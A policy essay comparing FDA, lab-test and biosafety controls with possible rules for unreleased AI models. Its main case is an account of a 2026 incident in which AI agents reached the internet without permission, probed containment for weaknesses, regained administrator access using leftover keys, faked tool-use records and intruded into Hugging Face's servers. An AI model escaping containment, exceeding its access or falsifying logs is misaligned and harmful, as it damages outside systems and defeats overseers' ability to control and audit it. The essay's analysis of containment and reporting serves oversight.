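The bill was still in committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2750 (119th) Bill Overview*. PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reported that civil rights, labour and consumer groups urged the Senate in August to remove federal AI sandbox provisions from the CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency bill. Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, which probably makes Cruz's version less likely to pass next year.

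### Changes of use and orders to stop

An American drug application has no fixed end date, but it can lapse if it isn't used. The FDA may declare an application inactive if no volunteers enter a trial for two years or every study stays on hold for one year, according to LegalFix's copy of *§ 312.45*. To resume, the sponsor must file an amended protocol and normally wait another 30 days. After five inactive years, the FDA may terminate the application, according to FindLaw's *§ 21.312.45 Inactive status*. These rules prevent a company from relying on an old permission years later without a new review.

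A change of use can also end the exemption. Under eCFR's *§ 312.44 Termination*, the FDA may terminate a sponsor's application to test a drug if the sponsor promotes the drug commercially beyond what the rules allow, runs a trial substantially differently from the protocol, or fails to report serious reactions. The sponsor usually gets 30 days to explain or correct the problem. If the FDA terminates the application, the sponsor must end every trial under it and recall or dispose of the unused drug. The expiry of a car exemption, by contrast, does not cover cars already made.

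Zoox had been giving free rides under an exemption for purposes such as research and demonstrations, and needed a new one before it could charge fares. Starting to charge is a visible change of use, but an AI company may move a model from testing to daily work without any comparable event.

The power to end an exemption early also varies. NHTSA can end a car exemption that no longer serves the public interest, and any interested person can petition it to do so. The SANDBOX Act would let the director revoke a waiver only if the company broke its agreement. If a product proved dangerous while the company was following the agreement, the director might have to wait until the next renewal to end the waiver.

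### Research kits in hospital laboratories

The label "research use only" shows how a change of use can go unnoticed. FDA rules let a manufacturer ship a diagnostic product that is still in the research phase without the usual review if the product is labeled "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." The exemption helps scientists, who often need a chemical or kit long before anyone knows whether it has a medical use.

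By the early 1990s, the FDA was concerned that hospital and commercial laboratories were buying research-only products to test patients. It drafted a policy in 1992 and another in 1998, but finalised neither. In 1997 it created a lawful category for some of the ingredients that laboratories use in their own tests, but many research-only products remained in clinical use.

In 2011 the FDA proposed that manufacturers stop selling research-only products to laboratories they knew were using them for diagnosis. Laboratories objected that they relied on some of these products, for example to identify types of leukaemia, when patients had no approved alternative. The FDA dropped the proposal in its final 2013 guidance and said it would instead consider all the circumstances, including how a company advertised a product and whether it helped customers use it for diagnosis. It has since sent warning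 letters to companies that promoted research-only products for patient care.

A manufacturer can therefore sell to a clinical laboratory, avoid mentioning patients and keep the exemption. The FDA warned that doctors and patients might unknowingly rely on tests of unproven accuracy. Nobody has a good count of the patients this has harmed, because the test report need not mention the label on the ingredients.

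### Laboratory-developed tests

Many of these products became parts of laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory makes and uses. Congress gave the FDA broad power over medical devices in 1976. The agency later interpreted this power to cover laboratory-developed tests, but generally chose not to enforce the rules against them. Most were then simple tests that a hospital ran for its own patients. Together, the two exemptions left a gap, because the manufacturer of the ingredients said it was selling for research and the laboratory said it was providing a service.

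Laboratories still had to meet federal standards for staff and quality control, but those standards do not require a laboratory to prove, before selling a test, that the result is useful for understanding a patient's health. By the 2000s, companies were selling complicated laboratory-developed tests by mail across the country.

In June 2008, LabCorp began selling OvaSure, a blood test for early ovarian cancer. A false alarm could lead a healthy woman to have her ovaries removed. The FDA argued that OvaSure fell outside the exemption because Yale researchers had designed it, and LabCorp withdrew the test that October. In 2015 the agency published 20 case studies of problematic tests, including OvaSure. The Association for Molecular Pathology, which represents many of the laboratories, disputed the cases and argued that FDA review would not have prevented many of the problems.

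Prenatal screening provides more recent evidence. In 2022, *The New York Times* found that positive results for several rare disorders were wrong about 85% of the time. Even an accurate test can have this problem when a disorder is rare. Suppose a disorder affects one in 4,000 pregnancies and a test detects every case but wrongly flags one healthy pregnancy in 1,000. Among 100,000 pregnancies, it would produce 25 correct positives and about 100 false ones, so 80% of the positive results would be wrong. The FDA warned that year that some patients had ended pregnancies without a confirming test. Federal review could have required laboratories to explain how a disorder's rarity affects the reliability of a positive result, though it would not have changed that effect.

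There is also good evidence of benefit. Kim and colleagues (2018), in *JAMA Oncology*, compared almost 7,000 results from quality exercises on three cancer genes and found that laboratory-developed and FDA-approved tests were both more than 97% accurate. However, the study covered well-understood genes and did not address OvaSure's problem, which was whether the substances in the blood reliably indicated early cancer.

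Covid-19 testing shows the value of speed. In February 2020, the federal emergency declaration required laboratories to get FDA authorisation for their own coronavirus tests, so their usual exemption ended when fast testing mattered most. The government's test was faulty, while university laboratories with working tests had to wait. On 29 February, the FDA let qualified laboratories begin testing before it had reviewed their applications. But FDA officials later reported that 82 of the first 125 applications from laboratories had problems with design or validation. Both the delay and the lack of checking caused problems, which is a reason to let laboratories start quickly and review them soon afterwards.

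The FDA tried to end the exemption in 2014 and gave up in 2016. A bill in Congress failed in 2022. In May 2024 the agency issued a rule to phase out the exemption in five stages, the first due in May 2025, according to McCarter & English's *Texas District Court Vacates FDA's Final Rule Expanding Oversight to Laboratory Tests*. Laboratories argued that the rule would slow the development of important tests and force laboratories to offer fewer tests, MedTech Dive reported.

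On 31 March 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal court in eastern Texas struck down the FDA's entire rule on lab-developed tests. He held that the tests were professional services, not devices, and so outside the FDA's authority. The agency did not appeal, according to AABB, a professional body that had opposed the rule (*FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule*, 2025). In September the FDA removed the words it had added to its regulations, "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". CLP's *FDA Withdraws Final Rule Regulating Lab Developed Tests* describes this as a return to the old policy of not enforcing the rules. But the FDA's position is weaker than before, because a court has now held that those rules do not cover these tests.

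The FDA never set an end date or a limit on scale for its exemption of laboratory-developed tests. It estimated that laboratories were offering about 80,000 of these tests by 2024, so ending the exemption would have disrupted care for many patients. An AI regulator that exempted internal models for even a few years could likewise face resistance to ending the exemption once companies had built their operations around those models.

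### Whether renewal brings a real review

A sunset, or expiry date, is supposed to prevent this. Research on sunsets mostly covers taxes, government agencies and security laws, so it is only indirect evidence about safety exemptions.

Rebecca Kysar's *Lasting Legislation* (2011) argues that temporary laws often don't get the careful second look that their supporters promise. Each deadline also gives the people who benefit a reason to lobby. For example, Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981, then extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) is more favourable, arguing that an expiry date lets lawmakers act while they know little about a problem and correct the law as they learn more.

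In the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance powers, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the other two, the power to demand business records, got serious scrutiny only after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the government was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The next deadline, in 2015, helped force Congress to restrict that power, mainly because the leak had supplied the evidence.

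The choice of reviewer also matters. About three dozen American states adopted sunset laws for their agencies in the 1970s and early 1980s. Many later dropped or suspended them because the reviews took a lot of work and abolished few agencies. Texas kept its system, which has a permanent staff and abolishes an agency unless the legislature votes to keep it. The system has closed or merged dozens of agencies.

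Renewal is more likely to be routine when it is the default, as in the SANDBOX Act. Utah's approach is better because officials may consider whether the company's participation has been useful so far and whether the state would learn more from an extension, according to the January 2025 text of the Utah Administrative Code's *Regulatory Mitigation*. An exemption also needs a replacement ready when it ends. The US pause on risky virus research ended in 2017, when a review panel was ready to replace it.

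### When a model's research status should end

Suppose a company retrains a coding model every week and never releases it. Three hundred of its engineers use the model, and each week's version replaces the last. A rule for ending the exemption that works for this model will probably work in simpler cases.

An exemption can end on a set date, such as six months after it starts. The six months have to run from the first version and cover everything the company trains from it. If they restarted with each version, the exemption would never expire, because no version lasts more than a week. The company could still restart the period by training a new model from scratch, but that is expensive for a frontier model. A date is easy to check and requires no judgment about danger, though it may come long after the model has become dangerous.

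An exemption could end when a system reaches a set number of users. A cap works for cars because each car adds roughly the same risk. Our company has only 300 users and may never have more, but one engineer can run a thousand copies of the model. Only a few OpenAI employees used the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, yet hundreds of agents took part. A cap on copies running at once would fit better, although a thousand copies correcting spelling are less dangerous than one with access to the company's servers.

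Ending the exemption at **a capability threshold** could catch a dangerous model before anyone relied on it. But weekly retraining can hide progress if the company compares each version only with the one before. If the model improves by 2% a week on some measure, no single update reaches a 10% trigger, yet the model is 2.8 times as good after a year. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full assessment would trigger a new assessment after five weeks. Some proposals for a waiting period before internal use already make this comparison. The company would still choose many of the tests, and better tools could make the model more capable without any retraining.

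An exemption could end when a model first gains access to outside systems. Retraining the model would not reset this trigger, because access depends on the model's connections. The trigger would have ended research status when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission in late May 2026. It would be too broad if it covered ordinary web searches, which many harmless experiments need. It should apply when a model is permitted to change or log in to systems outside the test, or when it gains any access that the company did not authorise. It would still miss a model that worked only on the company's own code.

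An exemption could end when the model is first used on real work. This comes closest to what people mean by the end of research, and it would cover the coding model from its first week. The company could call that week a trial, so the rule needs a visible test. One possible test is whether the company keeps the model's output for any purpose other than studying the model. Once engineers add the model's code to a product or use it to train another model, research status would end for that version and its successors. Company records would usually show when this happened. But this rule would act too late in some cases, because a model can do serious harm during testing, before it does any useful work.

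First use on real work seems the best main trigger for ending an exemption, with outside access as a second trigger for models still in testing. A time limit counted from the first version would end the exemption for a company that claimed to be testing indefinitely. Capability thresholds depend on tests that may be wrong, so they are better suited to deciding how strict the duties should be than to ending the exemption.

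A regulator can do all this without approving 52 versions a year. NHTSA plans to attach conditions to exemptions for self-driving cars, including where the cars may operate and what they may do. It can update these conditions as the driving software changes. An AI regulator could similarly limit the coding model's access and uses, let the company retrain it within those limits, and require a new decision when the company wants to widen them.

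## Would the medical and biosafety controls work for AI models?

Incident reports and the power to order a hold would work for unreleased AI models with fairly small changes. Waiting periods, independent review and containment would need more work, because AI lacks some of the conditions that make them effective in medicine and biology. Informed consent would protect very few of the people at risk.

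### Is AI more like a drug or a pathogen?

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, much as the FDA reviews drugs. The White House soon backed away from the idea. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro (2026) calls the comparison misplaced. He argues that drugs enter people's bodies, while AI models are "information products" closer to software or speech, and that American law has long rejected government approval of speech in advance. He adds that companies develop new models in months, whereas safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years.

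The speech argument is a good reason not to let officials approve what a chatbot may say, but it hardly applies to an agent that breaks into another company's servers. The speed argument applies to approval for sale, which takes years for drugs too. The conditions on a first drug trial are much lighter, and a company can usually start 30 days after applying.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei thinks the best analogy for AI is "cars, airplanes, or drugs", which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants outside testers to check large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model's release. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) had already pointed out that the FDA also checks whether a drug works, so it can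 weigh benefits against risks. The institute conceded that the FDA's hurdles reduce competition.

Pathogens are a closer match for unreleased AI models. Stix and colleagues looked at seven industries, including drugs and medical devices, but concentrated on biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides because their harms can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, makes the same comparison in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026). He calls escapes of AI models "lab leaks" and wants to require incident reports and extend federal cyber rules to models used only inside companies.

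In *Certified Uncertain*, Depp objects to any government safety certificate because no finite set of tests can cover every situation a changing system will meet. He would instead borrow a practice from drug manufacturers, who build quality into the process and keep checking it after production starts. This is a good argument for keeping conditions in place as long as a model is in use. Depp wants AI companies to adopt the practice voluntarily, although the basic rules for drug factories are legally binding.

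*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns of an "analogy trap" and criticises policies that treat AI as a mere instrument. Drugs and pathogens both differ from AI in some respects, so each control needs to be assessed separately for AI.

### Notice and a waiting period

A 30-day wait suits a first drug trial because the drug stays the same while FDA staff review the evidence about it. Volunteers then take the compound that the sponsor described. An AI company may retrain a model every week, which would produce four newer versions by the end of the wait.

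Versions of a model can differ in important ways. OpenAI studied a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. As the run went on, agents more often searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and shared information through channels they were not supposed to use. A notice filed before that run would have described a model that did these things less often.

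Wang's fingerprint rule avoids this problem, because staff may use only the exact version that the company filed. Giving notice then takes little effort and works about as well as it does for drugs. The waiting period is a greater burden, because staff have to keep using an older model, and it achieves little unless somebody tests the new one during that time.

### Independent review

AI regulators have far fewer experts to call on than drug regulators, who can turn to many doctors and statisticians with experience of earlier trials. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had nominally evaluated 40 models before release by May 2026. It also describes a dispute between the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies over who should do this work. If the intelligence agencies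 win, the results would be classified, and other scientists may be unable to check them. Even Castro, who opposes mandatory approval, wants Congress to give CAISI more money for evaluations.

Reviewers also lack agreed standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that an OpenAI regulatory plan covers overriding state laws in far more detail than how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who should assess models.

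An AI model, unlike a drug, may be able to alter its own trial records. According to Depp, METR and Redwood Research found faked records of tool use in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed after the Hugging Face intrusion. They had six days on site, about $400,000 in donated credits for using AI models, and no direct access to the main model. With some 1,300 long transcripts to read, they relied heavily on AI agents, which were sometimes unreliable. Independent review of AI therefore needs logs that the models cannot change, as well as more qualified people.

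### Containment and dose

Biologists can assign a containment level because they know roughly how dangerous an organism is and how it spreads. A virus may escape through a worn seal, but OpenAI's agents searched for weaknesses in the one service they were allowed to reach, and found new ones after the company rebuilt it. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. A test environment that has contained every model so far may therefore fail to contain one that is better at hacking.

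One advantage of AI containment is that companies can cheaply attack their own test environments again and again. OpenAI is building tools that use its models to do this. A regulator could require an environment to survive such an attack before anyone uses it to test a model without refusals. But an attack by the strongest model is itself a dangerous test. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio argued in *Science* that governance should allow for AI systems "that cannot be safely tested". The only safe containment rule for such a model may be not to run it.

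Drug trials also limit harm by starting with a small dose. AI has no agreed unit of dose, but the Hugging Face case suggests what to limit. OpenAI found that agents doing an extremely large amount of reasoning were mainly responsible. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. A cautious first test could use a few agents, a short time limit and tasks with known solutions, and later tests could relax one of these limits at a time. That might have exposed the agents' persistence before hundreds of them were working together.

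Measuring danger is harder, partly because a company would have an incentive to pick tests that put its model in a low-risk group. Banks have similarly chosen methods that lower their own risk estimates. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) describes how international rules now limit this by not letting the risk figure from a bank's own method fall below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. An AI regulator could use a standard test to set a minimum level of containment, whatever the company's own tests showed.

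### The power to order a hold

The FDA can stop a drug trial by telephone. In some ways it would be easier to stop an AI test, because the developer controls the computers and no patient loses a treatment. However, the developer has to find every copy of the model. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the research model's family, but the company found and shut down another version on 29 July. A regulator would therefore need companies to keep an inventory of their models. An order to stop a test wouldn't prevent someone who had stolen the weights from running the model. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread easily once their weights are out.

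The legal basis is weaker too. According to Belfer Center research, the United States has no comprehensive federal system for stopping deployment. In June 2026 the government instead used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic shut them down for weeks. Londoño (2026) objects in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that officials relied on verbal evidence and that no public standard defined a "safe" model. He opposes FDA-style approval for AI but concedes that the FDA must give technical reasons and follow due process.

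The FDA's clinical holds work partly because the sponsor knows what it must fix and when the agency has to reply. An AI regulator should also have to state its reasons and reply by a deadline, because otherwise companies could not tell a safety order from a political one.

### Informed consent

Consent works in a drug trial because researchers know who is at risk, can explain the danger and can let people leave. OpenAI could not have asked Hugging Face for consent, because it did not know its agents would go there. Laboratories have the same problem with their neighbours, so American biosafety rules require local committees to include community members and make their minutes public. An AI review board could include people from companies whose systems a model might reach.

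A duty to warn victims would also help, though only after the developer discovers what happened. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. Consent is still the right control for planned experiments on identifiable people, and requiring it would have ruled out the Reddit persuasion study.

### Reporting deadlines and the Hugging Face intrusion

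OpenAI's staff saw three warnings before the intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July 2026. The table shows when a report on each warning would have been due under each of four deadlines. The May date is approximate.

| Warning | 24 hours | 72 hours | 7 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents use the internet without permission | 27 May | 29 May | 2 June | 10 June |
| 27 June: responders trace an alert to agents in a hacking test | 28 June | 30 June | 4 July | 12 July (too late) |
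| 5 July: responders find that agents have administrator access | 6 July | 8 July | 12 July (too late) | 20 July (too late) |

With a 15-day deadline, the report on the June warning could have arrived one day after the intrusion began. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have been due by 30 June, 11 days before the intrusion. The difference between California's 15 days and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois could therefore have mattered if those laws had covered the event. Under any of the four deadlines, the report on the May warning would have been due before the intrusion began.

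For the July warning, a 72-hour deadline was too long to guarantee a report before OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Only a 24-hour deadline would have guaranteed one. The regulator would also have needed someone on duty at the weekend, because 27 June was a Saturday and 5 July a Sunday.

But a deadline doesn't help if the event doesn't have to be reported, and all three warnings were near misses, which California's law mostly leaves out. A deadline that ran only from when the company judged an event serious might also never have started on 27 June, because on-call staff decided that the test could continue. It would be better to start it when staff learn of a plain fact, such as an agent reaching a system it had no permission to use.

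A report also achieves little if nobody can order the test to stop. Suppose California's Office of Emergency Services had learned of the June warning on 30 June. It could have asked OpenAI to halt the test, but OpenAI already knew everything in the report and had decided to carry on. The report would have helped only if the office could overrule that decision or persuade OpenAI to change it.

Even a 24-hour deadline would have been too slow once the intrusion was under way, because the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Only the company could have reacted in time. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A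 law could make a rule like this binding, and regulators could use incident reports to check whether staff followed it.

Reports could also help other companies avoid the same failure. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes a central registry of incidents and near misses involving AI in biology that would build on reporting systems such as the one for select agents. A registry for frontier models could show whether agents at several companies were escaping through the same software.

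### How many models would a regulator have to review?

David Sacks has warned that an AI regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Whether he is right depends on what companies would have to file, and estimating the wait requires assumptions.

Suppose ten companies each have ten models in training or internal use, and save one version of each model a day. If the companies had to notify the regulator of every saved version, it would receive 36,500 notices a year. Spending an hour on each notice would take about 21 full-time staff. If one person spent six days reviewing each version, the regulator would need about 1,000 reviewers. Even six days may be too short, since METR and Redwood spent that long on site and reached only preliminary conclusions.

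The regulator could cut this load in three ways:

- **Capability thresholds:** a company files again when a model is 10% better than the last version reviewed. If models improve by 2% a week, that is about ten filings a year for each model.
- **Model families:** one filing covers every version that a company trains from the same base model. Suppose each company starts four families a year.
- **Risk tiers:** the ten riskiest models get a review every month, the next 30 need only a monthly notice, and the company keeps its own records on the rest.

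| Rule | Filings a year | Reviewers needed | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every saved version | 36,500 | About 1,000 | New tools or permissions for an old version |
| Capability threshold | 1,000 | About 27 | Bad habits that do not raise test scores |
| Model family | 40 | About 1 | Changes in later training |
| Risk tiers | 120 reviews and 360 notices | 3 or 4 | Models that the company puts in the wrong tier |

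A regulator could handle a thousand filings a year. The FDA's main drug centre received about 1,400 applications for trials in 2013, though it has far more staff than CAISI. A queue forms only if companies have to wait for approval. If they can start when a deadline passes, as in drug trials, they may do so before anyone has read the filing.

The Hugging Face case shows problems with two of the less burdensome rules. The research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the company had trained it to be more persistent and to work in teams. A size threshold would have treated the two alike. The model that regained administrator access on 19 July belonged to the same family as OpenAI's Astra but had different post-training. A single filing for the family might not have mentioned that difference.

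Fixed thresholds also go out of date. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects any given capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. A threshold based on training cost could therefore miss a model next year that is as capable as one it covers today.

The best compromise is probably to require one filing per model family, with a new filing whenever the company trains for a risky trait, such as persistence or hacking skill, or gives the model wider access. The regulator could then use risk tiers to decide which filings get a full review. It would have to audit some models that companies call low-risk, because putting a model in too low a tier would be the easiest way to avoid review.

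### Trials that would show which controls are worth their cost

Singer and colleagues call the choice between acting too early and waiting too long an "evidence dilemma", but some of the missing evidence would be fairly cheap to collect.

Independent review would be the easiest control to test. Researchers could plant faults in agents' logs, such as a faked record or an unauthorised login, and give similar sets of logs to a company's own staff, outside evaluators and a government team. If one team found 60% of the faults and another found 80%, a trial with about 80 planted faults per team would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

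Companies could test containment by letting each new model attack several standard test environments and publishing how often and how quickly it escaped. This would show whether more expensive environments contain models better than cheaper ones.

Anthropic's 14-day experiment could provide the first data on waiting periods. The company would need to record which problems it found during each wait, which it found later, and whether any finding changed how it used the model. If most serious problems appear only in daily use, as they did with Mythos Preview, better monitoring would help more than a longer wait. The company should also record the downsides of waiting, including any delay to safety research.

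OpenAI's logs may already contain evidence on how short reporting deadlines need to be. An investigator with access to them could check how many of the losses of control alleged in California's lawsuit followed an earlier warning, and how far ahead the warning came. If warnings usually come a month ahead, a 15-day deadline is short enough, but if they come two days ahead, even 72 hours is too long. Comparing California with Illinois would reveal less, because the largest developers must obey both laws and will probably work to the shorter deadline everywhere.
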